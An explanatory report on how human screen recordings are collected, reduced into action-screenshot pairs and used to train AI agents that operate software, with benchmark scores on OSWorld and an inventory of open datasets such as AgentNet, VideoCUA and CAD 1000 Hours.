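# Recording human computer use to train AI agents that operate software

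## Computer-use agents and the reasons for recording people

A computer-use agent is an AI model that operates software as a person does, by looking at the screen and issuing mouse and keyboard actions. It can fill in a web form, tidy a spreadsheet or change a setting in a program that can only be operated through its graphical interface. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of one such model, *GPT-6 Astra*, includes tasks such as updating customer records, organising a calendar, and installing and testing software.

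AI developers and their suppliers record people at work to train these agents. The raw capture, called a session recording, contains screen video or screenshots, mouse movements and keystrokes, and sometimes the person's spoken explanation. Outsiders can't easily tell how much these recordings contribute compared with what an agent can learn from its own attempts, because the companies with the strongest agents keep their training data private.

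### The loop, on one small task

A computer-use agent works in a loop. It receives an instruction in ordinary language and a screenshot, and it outputs one action. The computer carries out the action, and the agent receives a new screenshot. This repeats until the agent reports that the task is finished or reaches its limit on actions.

Suppose the instruction is "Show the dates in column B as year-month-day" and a spreadsheet is open in LibreOffice Calc, a free office program. One way through looks like this (the coordinates are invented):

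| Step | What the screen shows | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Column B reads 03/04/2026 and so on | Click the column header, at (212, 168) |
| 2 | Column B highlighted | Click the Format menu, at (318, 52) |
| 3 | Format menu open | Click "Cells…", at (352, 410) |
| 4 | Dialog box with a list of date formats | Click "1999-12-31", at (611, 388) |
| 5 | That format highlighted, with a preview | Click OK, at (702, 640) |
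| 6 | Column B reads 2026-04-03 and so on | End the task, reporting success |

The middle column shows the states and the right-hand column shows the actions. A state and the action that follows it make one step. A trajectory is the instruction plus the whole sequence of steps. It is called a demonstration if a person produced it while carrying out a stated task, and a rollout if an agent produced it.

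*OPENCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an open collection of tools, data and models for building such agents, uses twelve kinds of action. They cover the various clicks, moving and dragging the mouse, scrolling, typing text, pressing keys singly or together, waiting, and ending the task with a report of success or failure. It represents the state with only a screenshot, which is a simplification because a screenshot doesn't show what is on the clipboard or whether the file has been saved. Some other systems add the accessibility tree, the operating system's structured list of on-screen elements, which exists mainly for screen readers.

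In step 4, the agent must know that the year-month-day format is the right choice and also work out that it is at (611, 388), not one row higher. Finding the exact place on the screen that an instruction refers to is called grounding. Agents were seriously weak at this until recently. On ScreenSpot-Pro, a grounding test, Wang and colleagues' largest model scored 60.8% in 2025, and OpenAI reports 92.7% for GPT-6 Astra.

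### Why text from the web is not enough

A manual would reduce the whole table to one line: choose Format, then Cells, then pick a date format. That line gives the menu names in the right order but leaves out where the menus were, what the screen looked like after each click, whether the list of formats needed scrolling, and what the user did after opening the wrong dialog box. A language model can be trained on a great many such lines without a single example that pairs an instruction with a screenshot and a click.

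Early test results fit this account. In April 2024, XLANG Lab, a research group at the University of Hong Kong, and its collaborators released *OSWorld*, a set of 369 desktop tasks. At release, people completed 72.36% of the tasks and the best model completed 12.24%. The group attributed the failures mainly to poor grounding and missing knowledge of how the software works.

In *CUA-Suite*, Nayak, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue that even a demonstration loses information when developers reduce it to one still image per action, because the cursor's path and the screen's response between actions disappear. They therefore recorded experts at 30 frames per second. They left a direct comparison between training on video and training on stills to future experiments, so the benefit of the extra frames was still a conjecture.

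Models can learn part of computer use from text, though. According to XLANG Lab, OpenAI had not specifically trained its reasoning model o3 for computer use. On the 2025 revision of the test, o3 alone completed 23.0% of tasks, and it completed 51.0% when paired with Jedi, a small model that handles grounding, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results. Each figure comes from a single run, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that o3 could already work out a good deal of what to do and was much worse at finding where to click. Nayak and colleagues report that Jedi's developers generated synthetic interfaces for its training data, so a model can learn some grounding without recordings of people. But synthetic screens don't show which action a competent person took next, given everything that had happened so far.

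### Learning from demonstrations, and the alternative

The simplest way to use a demonstration is behaviour cloning, which trains the model to predict the action the demonstrator took in each recorded state. Formally, training looks for the model π that achieves

$$\max_{\pi} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(a_t \mid I, s_1, \ldots, s_t, a_1, \ldots, a_{t-1})$$

Here *I* is the instruction, *T* is the number of steps, and *t* is the current step. The states up to and including the current one are *s*₁ to *s*ₜ, the earlier actions are *a*₁ to *a*ₜ₋₁, and *a*ₜ is the action the person took next. The model, usually called the policy, is written π and assigns a probability to every possible next action. The bar means "given", so the expression inside the logarithm is the probability the model assigned to the person's actual next action, given the instruction, the states so far and the earlier actions.

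The probability of reproducing the whole recorded sequence is the product of the probabilities at each step, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum. It also penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A model that gave the recorded action a probability of 0.9 adds about −0.1 to the sum, while one that gave it 0.1 adds about −2.3. Since the model writes its actions as text, it learns by the same word-by-word prediction as ordinary language models. In practice, developers also trim the history. By default, Wang and colleagues give the model three screenshots and short written descriptions of the actions in earlier steps.

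The formula does not measure whether the task got done. In Calc, the shortcut Ctrl+1 opens the same dialog box as steps 2 and 3, but if the demonstrator used the menu, the formula penalises a model that favours the shortcut as much as one that favours a wrong menu. Wang and colleagues allow for this in their offline test by listing several acceptable actions for each step. The formula also covers only the states that the demonstrator reached, so an agent that strays from them can make one error after another.

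Reinforcement learning is the other main way to train an agent. The agent attempts the task without being given the right actions, a program checks the outcome, and the training procedure makes the actions in successful attempts more likely. For the spreadsheet, the program would check the format of column B, so the agent could use either the menu or the shortcut. People build the tasks and checkers instead of demonstrating the actions, and this takes a lot of work. XLANG Lab wrote in *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) that reliable rewards had taken more human effort than it had imagined. An agent that almost never succeeds also has almost no successful actions to reinforce, which is a reason to train it on demonstrations first and use reinforcement learning afterwards.

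How much each method contributed to the leading agents is uncertain. In that July 2025 post, XLANG Lab attributed the leading models' success mainly to extensive human trajectory data. But the same post ranks systems built around o3 highest, which is in some tension with that explanation. OpenAI attributes GPT-6 Astra to work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment.

### From macro recorders to commercial agents

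Recording a person to automate their work is an old idea. Macro recorders, which office programs have offered for decades, store a user's commands or input events and play them back. A simple macro repeats them exactly, so it does the wrong thing if the dates move from column B to column C or a window opens somewhere else. Researchers in programming by demonstration, a field that took shape in the 1980s and 1990s, tried to solve this problem with software that inferred a general procedure from a few examples, such as that the user meant "every column of dates" and not "column B". Their systems usually depended on special access to one application.

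Researchers returned to the question once models could interpret screens and web pages, and the new approach needed far more examples. In 2023 researchers released Mind2Web, a dataset of 2,350 tasks that people had demonstrated on websites, and Android in the Wild, a similar dataset for phones. XLANG Lab counts about 30,000 instructions in the phone dataset. Desktop datasets came later, and AgentNet, by Wang and colleagues, was among the first large ones.

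Anthropic offered computer use in its Claude models as a public test in October 2024, and OpenAI launched its agent, Operator, in January 2025. Steel.dev's *OSWorld* (2026), a running list of published scores on the OSWorld benchmark, reports that Operator completed 32.6% of the tasks when limited to 50 steps.

### OSWorld-Verified and the scores of autumn 2026

Most later results use OSWorld-Verified, the July 2025 revision of OSWorld. Each task starts a virtual machine, a simulated computer, in a prepared state. The agent receives an everyday request, such as turning on the "Do Not Track" setting in the Chrome browser or reopening the last closed tab. When the agent stops, a script written for that task checks the machine. The success rate is the share of tasks that pass. Developers may omit eight tasks that depend on Google Drive, which leaves 361.

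The research organisation Epoch AI points out that only the machine's final state counts, so an agent loses no points for reaching it in an unusual way. About 8% of the tasks are impossible by design, and the correct response is to say so. An agent that declared every task impossible would therefore, in principle, score about 8%, which makes the 12.24% scored in 2024 look even weaker.

The revision dealt with more than 300 reported problems and took about ten people two months. Websites had changed or begun to block automated visitors. Some instructions were ambiguous. For example, "fill all blank cells" could mean the whole sheet or one range. Some scripts rejected correct answers, such as a spreadsheet formula that differed from the expected one but gave the same result.

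These are useful reference points for older scores. All rows except the first two and the last come from the official results that Yutori reproduces.

| Date | System | Success rate | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Best model at launch | 12.2% | Original OSWorld |
| April 2024 | People | 72.4% | Original OSWorld |
| July 2025 | OpenAI computer-use-preview | 31.3% | 50 steps |
| July 2025 | Claude 4 Sonnet | 43.9% | 50 steps |
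| October 2025 | OpenCUA-72B | 45.0% | 100 steps |
| October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.9% | 100 steps |
| March 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.1% | 100 steps |
| July 2026 | Intelligence-Indeed Agent | 90.2% | 100 steps, may also write code |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% | 100 steps |
| By October 2026 | Qwen3.8-Max | 86.1% | Developer's own figure |

In autumn 2026, the leading models complete about 86% of the tasks through the ordinary interface, and the best system that can also write code completes about 90%. The best open model in late 2025 scored 45%, about half the current leading score. The leading scores are also higher than the human score, though people were tested on the original tasks, before the repairs.

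Small differences between these scores mean little. H Company's Holo3 averaged 80.4% over two runs with a standard deviation of 2.2 points, so Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Fable 5 are effectively tied. Test conditions make a larger difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.9% with 15 steps, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.1% in the official results and 78.5% in Anthropic's own, which used a revised version of the software that connects the model to the machine.

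The scripts that grade agents still make mistakes. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Qian (2026) audited 150 trajectories that five tests had marked as failures and found 15.3% of the verdicts wrong, mostly because the checker had rejected a valid result. If that rate held for OSWorld-Verified, a score of 86% would be about two points too low. But the audit covered only failures, so it doesn't show how many passes were undeserved. Grading the process more strictly lowers scores. In *OSWorld-Pro*, Dong (2026) split more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals and scored Claude Opus 5 at 75.7%, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld.

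The larger reservation is that even the best agents leave most long tasks unfinished. In June 2026 XLANG Lab released OSWorld 2.0, whose 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, according to Epoch AI. The tasks need about 318 tool calls each, compared with about 30 in the original OSWorld. In July Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (2026) reported a best full-completion rate of 20.6% and called the reliance on larger models and more computation a dead end. That verdict looks premature, because the best rate on Steel.dev's list has since reached 32.0%. Partial scores, which give credit for each checkpoint reached, are much higher, at 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra on the tasks that work offline. Neither measure is comparable with OSWorld-Verified.

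Developers are now looking for training material in this kind of work. OpenAI's *Advancing computer use with Ironclad* (2026) describes the company's work with a contract software maker to turn contracting workflows into tasks for training and testing OpenAI's agents.

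## Tool documentation: how a screen recording becomes training examples

A session recording begins as a video file and a long list of input events, but behaviour cloning needs a short series of screens, each paired with one action. The AgentNet Tool is a well-documented example of how developers make this conversion. Wang and colleagues built it to collect the AgentNet dataset and released its code in September 2025. Commercial developers' private methods may differ.

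### What the tool records

Annotators, the people who make the recordings, install the tool on their own computers. It runs in the background and captures screen video, mouse and keyboard events, and accessibility trees. Much of the tool comes from existing open-source software. OBS Studio, a free program for recording and streaming video, captures the screen. The input tracking builds on DuckAI's DuckTrack, which records the mouse, keyboard and screen to build datasets of computer use, and OpenAdaptAI's OpenAdapt, which connects multimodal models to desktop and web interfaces. The code that reads accessibility trees follows OSWorld's.

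DuckTrack writes one line of text for each input event, giving the time, the type of event and, for mouse events, the pointer's position in pixels. Moving the pointer across the screen can produce more than a hundred lines. The log is detailed enough for DuckTrack to play back the whole session, like a macro. However, DuckAI warns that DuckTrack misses mouse movement in programs that read the mouse directly, as video games do. The log can also have gaps because users can pause the recording before they type a password or card number.

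To save time, the AgentNet Tool keeps only the essential attributes of each element in the accessibility tree. A browser plugin saves the HTML of web pages. Fetching this data still takes a moment, and XLANG Lab warns annotators in its guide, *Annotation Pipeline*, not to click or type while the tool's icon is red, because the recording would be incomplete. Annotators therefore have to pause for the tool, although Wang and colleagues designed it not to disrupt people's work. On Windows, annotators can stop a recording with Ctrl+Shift+T, which is also Chrome's shortcut for reopening a closed tab, so they presumably have to reopen tabs another way.

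### Action reduction

A typical task can produce thousands of input events. An agent that had to predict each one would need a hundred or more predictions to press one button. The tool therefore applies a fixed set of rules, which Wang and colleagues call action reduction.

The tool cuts the most data from mouse movement. It treats movement as preparation for a click or a drag and keeps only the start and end positions. It also combines consecutive scroll-wheel turns in the same direction, so eight small scrolls down become one scroll of eight, but a scroll down followed by a scroll up remains two actions.

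The tool joins consecutive key presses into a string of text. If the person holds a modifier key such as Ctrl while pressing another key, the tool records a hotkey instead, so that copying with Ctrl+C doesn't leave a stray "c" in the text. It also combines two clicks in quick succession into a double-click, and records pressing the mouse button, moving the mouse and releasing the button as a single drag.

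The output consists of commands from PyAutoGUI, a Python library that controls the mouse and keyboard, plus a few additions. A line such as `click(x, y)` can therefore both describe what the demonstrator did and make an agent do it. These are the commands, with their share of all actions in the 41,428 tasks that Wang and colleagues counted:

| Command | Meaning | Windows | macOS | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
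| `click` | Click at a position | 60.0% | 57.2% | 63.6% |
| `rightClick` | Click with the right button | 1.1% | 1.0% | 2.4% |
| `middleClick` | Click with the middle button | 0.01% | 0% | 0% |
| `doubleClick` | Click twice | 2.0% | 2.2% | 3.2% |
| `tripleClick` | Click three times | 0% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| `moveTo` | Move the pointer without clicking | 9.0% | 9.0% | 4.5% |
| `dragTo` | Drag to a position | 4.4% | 3.5% | 2.3% |
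| `scroll` | Scroll up or down | 4.5% | 5.5% | 2.1% |
| `hscroll` | Scroll sideways | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| `write` | Type a string of text | 7.9% | 7.7% | 9.8% |
| `press` | Press one key, such as Enter | 5.3% | 6.4% | 3.8% |
| `hotkey` | Press a combination of keys | 1.5% | 2.5% | 2.2% |
| `wait` | Wait a few seconds | None | None | None |
| `terminate` | End the task, reporting success or failure | 4.4% | 4.4% | 5.9% |

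The published shares add up to 100% without any `wait` actions, because the rules only combine input events and a person waiting for a page to load produces none. An agent sometimes needs to wait, so it has to learn this from another source.

### Matching each action to a frame

Each action also needs a picture of the screen as it was when the person chose that action. The video frame at the time of the click is too late, because the pointer is already on the target. A model trained on such frames can do well in training by outputting the pointer's position, without learning which button to press. When it later operates a computer itself, the pointer is wherever its last action left it, so the model would tend to click the same spot again. Erasing the pointer from the frame wouldn't fully solve the problem, because many buttons light up when the pointer is over them.

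Wang and colleagues describe this as leaking future information. They address it as part of what they call state-action matching. For each click, the software finds the moment when the pointer began to move towards the target, then searches backwards for the last visually distinct frame and uses that as the state. After the final action, it adds a closing frame and a `terminate` command.

However, an earlier frame can miss the button someone eventually clicks, for example if they start moving the pointer towards a dialog box that is still opening.

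When Nayak and colleagues tested models on their own recordings, they used a simpler remedy, taking the frame halfway between the previous action and the current one. If two clicks came at 10 and 14 seconds, they would pair the second click with the frame from 12 seconds. This method doesn't require knowing when the pointer began to move, but the pointer may already have reached its target by the midpoint. If someone moves to a button straight away and then spends two seconds rereading a form before clicking, the midpoint frame shows the pointer on the button, which reveals where to click.

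ServiceNow's *VideoCUA*, the download page for the video part of CUA-Suite, includes a conversion script that extracts the frames at each action's timestamp. Training directly on those frames risks reintroducing the leak that Nayak and colleagues avoided in their test.

Drags need the same care. In one of Nayak and colleagues' published examples, a person draws a circle in Krita, a painting program. The frame for the drag already shows the complete outline and its width and height, 1,282 by 1,314 pixels, so a model could read the drag's end point from the picture.

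### A worked example

The following recording is invented. Someone has a list of expenses open in LibreOffice Calc, on a screen 1,920 pixels wide and 1,080 high. The task is "Add up column C in cell C61 and make the total bold, then rename the sheet March and save the file". It takes 19 seconds, which is 570 frames of video at 30 frames per second, and it produces 415 input events. The log begins like this, in a format modelled on DuckTrack's:

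```
{"time_stamp": 0.84, "action": "scroll", "dx": 0, "dy": -1}
    ... 7 more scroll events
{"time_stamp": 2.10, "action": "move", "x": 911, "y": 540}
    ... 161 more move events
{"time_stamp": 3.52, "action": "move", "x": 253, "y": 819}
{"time_stamp": 3.71, "action": "click", "x": 253, "y": 819, "pressed": true}
{"time_stamp": 3.79, "action": "click", "x": 253, "y": 819, "pressed": false}
{"time_stamp": 5.02, "action": "press", "key": "="}
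{"time_stamp": 5.09, "action": "release", "key": "="}
    ... 28 more key events for the rest of the formula
```

Pointer movements account for 345 of the 415 events. Another 54 come from the keyboard, since each key produces one event on the way down and another on the way up. The remaining 16 are mouse-button events and turns of the wheel. Reduction and matching leave eleven pairs:

| Step | Frame (seconds) | What the frame shows | Action | Raw events |
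|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | Top of the expenses list | `scroll(0, -8)` | 8 |
| 2 | 2.07 | Row 61 now visible | `click(0.1318, 0.7583)` | 165 |
| 3 | 5.00 | Empty cell C61 selected | `write("=sum(c2:c60)")` | 30 |
| 4 | 8.73 | Formula typed in C61 | `press("enter")` | 2 |
| 5 | 9.57 | Total in C61, cell C62 selected | `click(0.1318, 0.7583)` | 2 |
| 6 | 10.27 | C61 selected | `hotkey("ctrl", "b")` | 4 |
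| 7 | 11.97 | Total in bold, sheet still called Sheet1 | `doubleClick(0.0917, 0.9370)` | 186 |
| 8 | 15.07 | Box for the sheet's new name | `write("March")` | 12 |
| 9 | 16.47 | "March" typed in the box | `press("enter")` | 2 |
| 10 | 17.57 | Sheet renamed | `hotkey("ctrl", "s")` | 4 |
| 11 | 18.97 | File saved | `terminate("success")` | 0 |

The click in step 2 came at 3.71 seconds, but the pointer started moving at 2.10, so the frame for that step comes from just before the movement. Likewise, the frame for step 3 comes from before the first character was typed, because a later frame would already show part of the formula.

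In step 5 the person clicks C61 again without moving the mouse, so the pointer is on the target in every recent frame. This does no harm, because an agent that had just clicked C61 would see the same thing.

In step 7, the person first moved the pointer up towards the Format menu, then changed their mind and went to the sheet tab. The pairs leave out this detour, which is recorded in the log.

### From pairs to a training file

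Annotators check each recording before anything leaves their computer. The tool displays every reduced action beside a short video clip and a description of the element the person clicked. The description comes from the accessibility tree or the page's HTML, and if those contain too little text, the tool uses a GPT model's guess. Annotators then delete any action that isn't needed to complete the task.

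Wang and colleagues deliberately accept demonstrations with mistakes, because a model trained only on perfect runs has no examples of noticing and correcting an error. But an annotator who applies the deletion test strictly during clean-up will remove some of those mistakes and their corrections.

The annotator also writes the task instruction, which XLANG Lab wants to be clear enough for another person to follow without a list of clicks. "Make some changes to the website" is too vague because it names neither the site nor the changes. After the upload, the project team grades the task as rejected, ok, good or excellent. It rejects tasks of fewer than five steps and asks annotators for more than fifteen, so the invented spreadsheet task would be short by that standard.

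XLANG Lab's *AgentNet Dataset* documents the finished file. Each trajectory contains the instruction and a list of steps, each with an image filename and a PyAutoGUI command. Positions are fractions of the screen's width and height, so recordings from a small laptop and a 4K monitor use the same scale. In the sample record, a click on cell C2 is at (0.1632, 0.2711), which would be about (313, 293) on the screen in the worked example. Another model adds written reasoning to each step and flags steps that look wrong or redundant, and training skips the flagged steps.

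During training, each remaining step becomes a separate example. For step 7 of the invented recording, the model would receive the instruction, short descriptions of the earlier actions, and the screenshots for steps 5, 6 and 7. It would then produce the double-click on the sheet tab and the reasoning for it. Only this response counts towards the training objective. The 19-second recording yields up to eleven examples.

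### What reduction discards

The eleven pairs are enough to repeat the task, but they no longer contain the pointer's path or the pauses. This matters little for most office work, because the agent can put the pointer on a button in one jump.

In some tasks, though, the mouse movement itself matters. A `dragTo` command has a single end point, so a freehand curve in a drawing program becomes a straight line. Someone who widens a column until the text fits reacts to the screen throughout the drag, but reduction keeps only where they stopped.

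Pauses can be informative too. A person who stops for four seconds before confirming a deletion was probably checking something, but the resulting training pair looks the same as one from a routine click.

Wang and colleagues found that their agents commonly failed at fine selections. In one task, the agent had to turn the 2 in "H2O" into a subscript, and it often selected neighbouring characters as well. A person would watch the highlight grow and stop at the right character, so recordings of that adjustment might help. But Wang and colleagues classify the failure as imprecise grounding, which developers could also work on with more finely labelled screenshots.

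### Screenshots or continuous video

Because of these losses, Nayak and colleagues kept the continuous video in their VideoCUA dataset, along with a log of inputs timed to the millisecond. They argue mainly that continuous recordings could serve future training methods without anyone having to repeat the work, since a developer can extract screenshots from a video at any time but can't reconstruct the video from screenshots.

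One such method is continuous control, in which the agent steers the pointer while watching the screen instead of jumping to coordinates. Another is a world model, which predicts how the screen will change after an action, so an agent could preview the effect of a click before making it. Training one requires a record of the screen's immediate response to each action, which sparse screenshots often miss. Video could also help train models that judge whether an agent has finished its task, because loading indicators and other brief signals may appear only between actions.

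Nayak and colleagues slightly overstate what their data covers when they call it a superset of what current methods need. The task folders that ServiceNow describes contain a video and an action log but no accessibility trees, which the AgentNet Tool does capture. The log is also already somewhat reduced. In the sample entry, a double-click is one event with a click count of two. In the Krita example, each pointer movement appears as a single `moveTo`, so a researcher using that version would have to recover the pointer's path from the video.

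The main objection to training on video is the amount of data the model must process. VideoCUA has about 6 million frames for about 10,000 tasks, or about 600 per task, although the average task lasts only about 20 seconds. AgentNet has about 19 screenshots per task. According to Wang and colleagues, including two more screenshots in the model's input adds about 3,000 tokens (the units in which a model reads its input), or about 1,500 per screenshot.

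At that rate, all the frames of an average VideoCUA task would take roughly 900,000 tokens, compared with about 28,000 for the screenshots of an average AgentNet task. Wang and colleagues trained two of their smaller models with a sequence length of 32,768 tokens. Developers can reduce the token count by sampling fewer frames, or by compressing them as the makers of the video-trained model FDM-1 did.

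Some evidence also suggests that extra images bring diminishing returns. Wang and colleagues trained a small model on 7,000 trajectories with one, three or five screenshots per example. On OSWorld, three screenshots worked substantially better than one, but five brought only a marginal further gain, and training took longer to converge. This is indirect evidence about video, because the extra screenshots came from earlier steps, whereas video would add frames from between the steps.

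In Nayak and colleagues' test, a human annotator checked 576 steps that Wang and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model had predicted in professional desktop programs. The predicted action was correct in 85.9% of the steps, but only 52.4% of the actions that needed a position landed on the right element. Finding a button on a still screen doesn't require information about motion, so for a model at this level, labelled screenshots look like the more direct way to reduce these position errors.

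Developers can store recordings in one format and train on another. The AgentNet Tool records full video, but the training examples contain only frames from it. This explains why Wang and colleagues list video among AgentNet's features, while Nayak and colleagues, who count only video released with a dataset, mark it as missing. A developer who trains on screenshots but keeps the video can return to the frames in between if a later method needs them. However, storing the video takes more disk space and leaves a longer-lasting record of whatever else appeared on the annotator's screen.

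## Dataset inventories: which tasks have been recorded

Most openly released recordings show one person doing a short, self-contained task in popular or free software. Open recordings of work that lasts hours come mainly from computer-aided design.

### Everyday tasks on personal computers

AgentNet contains 22,625 tasks, with about 12,000 on Windows, 5,000 on macOS and 5,000 on Ubuntu, a version of Linux. The tasks average 18.6 steps and cover more than 140 applications and 190 websites. Nearly half involve web applications.

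The OpenCUA project page gives examples of tasks annotators performed, including calculating the average and standard deviation of students' scores in Google Sheets, buying the Kindle edition of a computer vision textbook on Amazon, and setting the fonts, colours and effects for each slide layout in PowerPoint.

Wang and colleagues divide the tasks into four domains: work, daily life, professional, and system and web setup. The 100 Windows and macOS tasks they chose as a representative test set give a rough idea of the balance, with 38 work tasks, 29 daily life, 24 professional and 9 setup.

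The project aimed for tasks of more than 15 steps and set a minimum of five, which kept out the shortest ones. The tasks are still fairly quick, since annotators completed about ten an hour, presumably including time to check the recording and write the instruction.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, classified 30.6% of the tasks as using more than one application or website and 12.9% as requiring professional knowledge. The second figure partly reflects who made the recordings. Students supplied 42% of the uploads that the project accepted before final verification, and the rest came from annotation companies and a crowd-work site. Annotators chose their own tasks within a list of popular software, because not everyone knew the professional tools. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some annotators may not have known the most efficient way to do a task. The dataset therefore shows what a computer-literate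 person can comfortably do, which may differ from what a particular job requires.

### Short tasks in open-source software

VideoCUA has about 10,000 tasks in 87 open-source applications and about 55 hours of video, an average of about 20 seconds per task. A separate measurement gives a similar average. In *Cursor Streams*, McNally (2026) combined three open datasets of human recordings, including 8,598 VideoCUA sessions that last 50.5 hours in total, or 21 seconds each.

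In the earlier Krita example, the annotator then fills the circle with green and adds an inner shadow. Another task begins with copying a presentation to a new folder. Nayak and colleagues also list simple tasks, such as renaming a folder, and more complex ones, such as adding subtitles to a video. The average is 20 seconds, so some tasks could be longer, but not many. The whole collection amounts to less than seven eight-hour days for one person.

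The 87 applications fall into 12 categories. Productivity has 19 applications and software development has 14, but finance and business analytics has only three. The total includes ten components of the office suites LibreOffice and OnlyOffice, each counted as a separate application.

Nayak and colleagues chose open-source software partly because its licences let them release the data freely. They argue that this barely reduces coverage, since LibreOffice looks and works much like Microsoft Office. That argument is reasonable for word processors and spreadsheets but much weaker for software such as an insurer's own claims system, which has no open-source equivalent.

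Nayak and colleagues asked their annotators, whom they call experts, to design tasks they would perform at work. The annotators, reviewers and managers, about 70 people in all, came from a data-labelling company. All the annotators had at least a bachelor's degree in a technical field and experience in data labelling and user interface research. Those qualifications don't imply knowledge of accounting, so the tasks in GnuCash, an accounting program, may not resemble an accountant's work.

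Each task took 60 to 90 minutes of labour, including quality checks, for a 20-second recording. One large job was drawing a box around every visible element in selected frames and labelling it.

Those labelled frames make up GroundCUA. Feizi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations*, count 55,568 screenshots and 3.56 million labelled elements, an average of 64 per screenshot. The average element covers 0.13% of the image, equal in area to a square about 52 pixels wide on a 1,920-by-1,080 screen.

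Feizi and colleagues used a model to turn these labels into instructions such as "Open a new tab". Other instructions refer to the magnifying-glass icon next to the search bar, or the icon between "Undo" and "Redo". Each instruction refers to one element on one screen, so GroundCUA provides data for grounding but not for learning a sequence of actions. Its element count includes many repeats, because a toolbar button is counted again in every screenshot where it appears.

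### Screens collected by people and programs

*ScaleCUA* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) is less clearly a collection of human work, because both human experts and automated agents produced its data. It covers Windows, macOS, Linux, Android, iOS and the web. The researchers first tried agents driven by AI models such as GPT-4o, but these explored too narrow a range of screens. A program that chose actions at random, with rules to avoid redundant exploration, reached many more screens.

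The dataset includes 17.1 million grounding examples and about 19,000 trajectories, which average nine steps. Only about 4,000 of the trajectories have a clear goal. Liu and colleagues call the other 15,000 or so weak-semantic trajectories. One example is a stretch of random exploration that happens to form a sensible sequence. A model can learn from these what a click does, but they don't show how a person would complete a task.

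The human experts worked towards goals in productivity, entertainment and system operations. Liu and colleagues used experts because the automatically collected data contained many errors, including badly placed boxes around screen elements.

### Longer recordings

At least two open datasets contain more hours of human recording than VideoCUA, which Nayak and colleagues describe as the largest open collection of expert video for desktop computer use.

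McNally's collection includes 2,751 sessions from the PSAI dataset, which total 95.6 hours, or about two minutes each. These sessions are longer than VideoCUA's but not necessarily harder. In a sample record from the dataset's download page, *computer use data psai*, the task is to search the Fox News website for its privacy policy, and it is labeled "easy". The record dates from July 2025, so at least some of these recordings are older than CUA-Suite.

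The other dataset, *CAD 1000 Hours*, contains 1,021.64 hours of recorded work in 597 workflows, which average about 1.7 hours each. It covers ten software packages for design, structural analysis and rendering, including AutoCAD, SOLIDWORKS and Revit. Recordings in SketchUp, a 3D modelling program, average nearly three hours.

Each workflow comes with the screen video, a log of mouse and keyboard events, the task instructions, the source files, the finished design files and criteria for grading them. A developer could use the same material to train an agent on the recorded actions and to test whether it can produce the finished design. The download page gives no author, licence or release date, and no information about who did the work or whether the designs were for real clients. AutoCAD alone accounts for 49% of the hours, so the dataset covers one kind of work in depth but has a narrow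 range.

The table summarises these datasets. The PSAI figures cover only the sessions in McNally's collection.

| Dataset | Size | Average length | Software | Who performed the actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentNet | 22,625 tasks, about 421,000 screenshots | 18.6 steps | Over 140 applications and 190 websites | People |
| VideoCUA | About 10,000 tasks, 55 hours | About 20 seconds | 87 open-source applications | People |
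| GroundCUA | 55,568 screenshots, 3.56 million elements | Single screens | The same 87 applications | People |
| ScaleCUA | About 19,000 trajectories, 2 million screenshots | 9 steps | Six platforms | People and programs |
| PSAI | 2,751 sessions, 95.6 hours | About 2 minutes | Includes websites | People |
| CAD 1000 Hours | 597 workflows, 1,022 hours | About 1.7 hours | 10 design and engineering packages | People |

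### Why the sizes are hard to compare

The table mixes tasks, screenshots and hours, which can't be reliably converted into one another. To compare VideoCUA with ScaleCUA, Nayak and colleagues treat ScaleCUA's 2 million screenshots as frames of a 30-frame-per-second video, which gives about 18.5 hours, and conclude that VideoCUA is more than 2.5 times as large.

This counts images correctly but is a misleading measure of recorded activity, because consecutive video frames are often almost identical, while one screenshot in a trajectory may represent a whole step. By the same method, AgentNet's 421,000 screenshots would amount to less than four hours of video.

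VideoCUA has more images than AgentNet but, by a rough estimate, fewer steps. The 576 steps in Nayak and colleagues' human check came from 49 VideoCUA tasks, or about 12 steps per task. If that is typical, a step in VideoCUA takes about 1.7 seconds and the dataset has only about 120,000 steps, less than a third of AgentNet's. At that pace, AgentNet's steps would represent about 200 hours of activity. The 49 tasks are a small sample, but VideoCUA would still have fewer steps even if the estimate were far off.

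ScaleCUA's 19,000 trajectories contain about 170,000 steps, so more than 90% of its 2 million screenshots must come from outside those trajectories.

Papers sometimes describe the same dataset differently, even in the number of tasks. For Android in the Wild, the 2023 phone dataset, Nayak and colleagues list 715,000 tasks, which seems to be the number of demonstrations. Wang and colleagues list 2,346 tasks, presumably a subset, and Liu and colleagues count about 30,000 separate instructions. *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents* (2026) lists 7,000 agent trajectories for ScaleCUA, which may be only the part it used, while Liu and colleagues' paper introducing ScaleCUA reports 19,000. Liu and colleagues' comparison table lists AgentNet as collected automatically, although people recorded it.

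A large dataset can also cover few applications. *DeskForge* (2026) describes a dataset with 1.21 million desktop screens and 159.7 million labelled elements, about 45 times as many elements as GroundCUA, but it covers 19 applications, compared with GroundCUA's 87. The *T2T Technical Report* (2026) describes 45,049 trajectories, about twice AgentNet's total, but the developers synthesised them from tutorial videos, and only 29% are for desktop software.

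Adding the datasets together would count some recordings more than once, because GroundCUA and VideoCUA come from the same sessions, and McNally's 156-hour collection includes most of VideoCUA.

### How the recorded tasks compare with office work

The closest evidence on occupations comes from the benchmarks used to test agents, not the recordings used to train them. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) examined 43 benchmarks with 72,342 tasks. They used a language model to match a sample of about 10,000 tasks to the occupations and skills in O*NET, a US government database of jobs. In a check of 90 tasks, the model and two human annotators agreed about 90% of the time.

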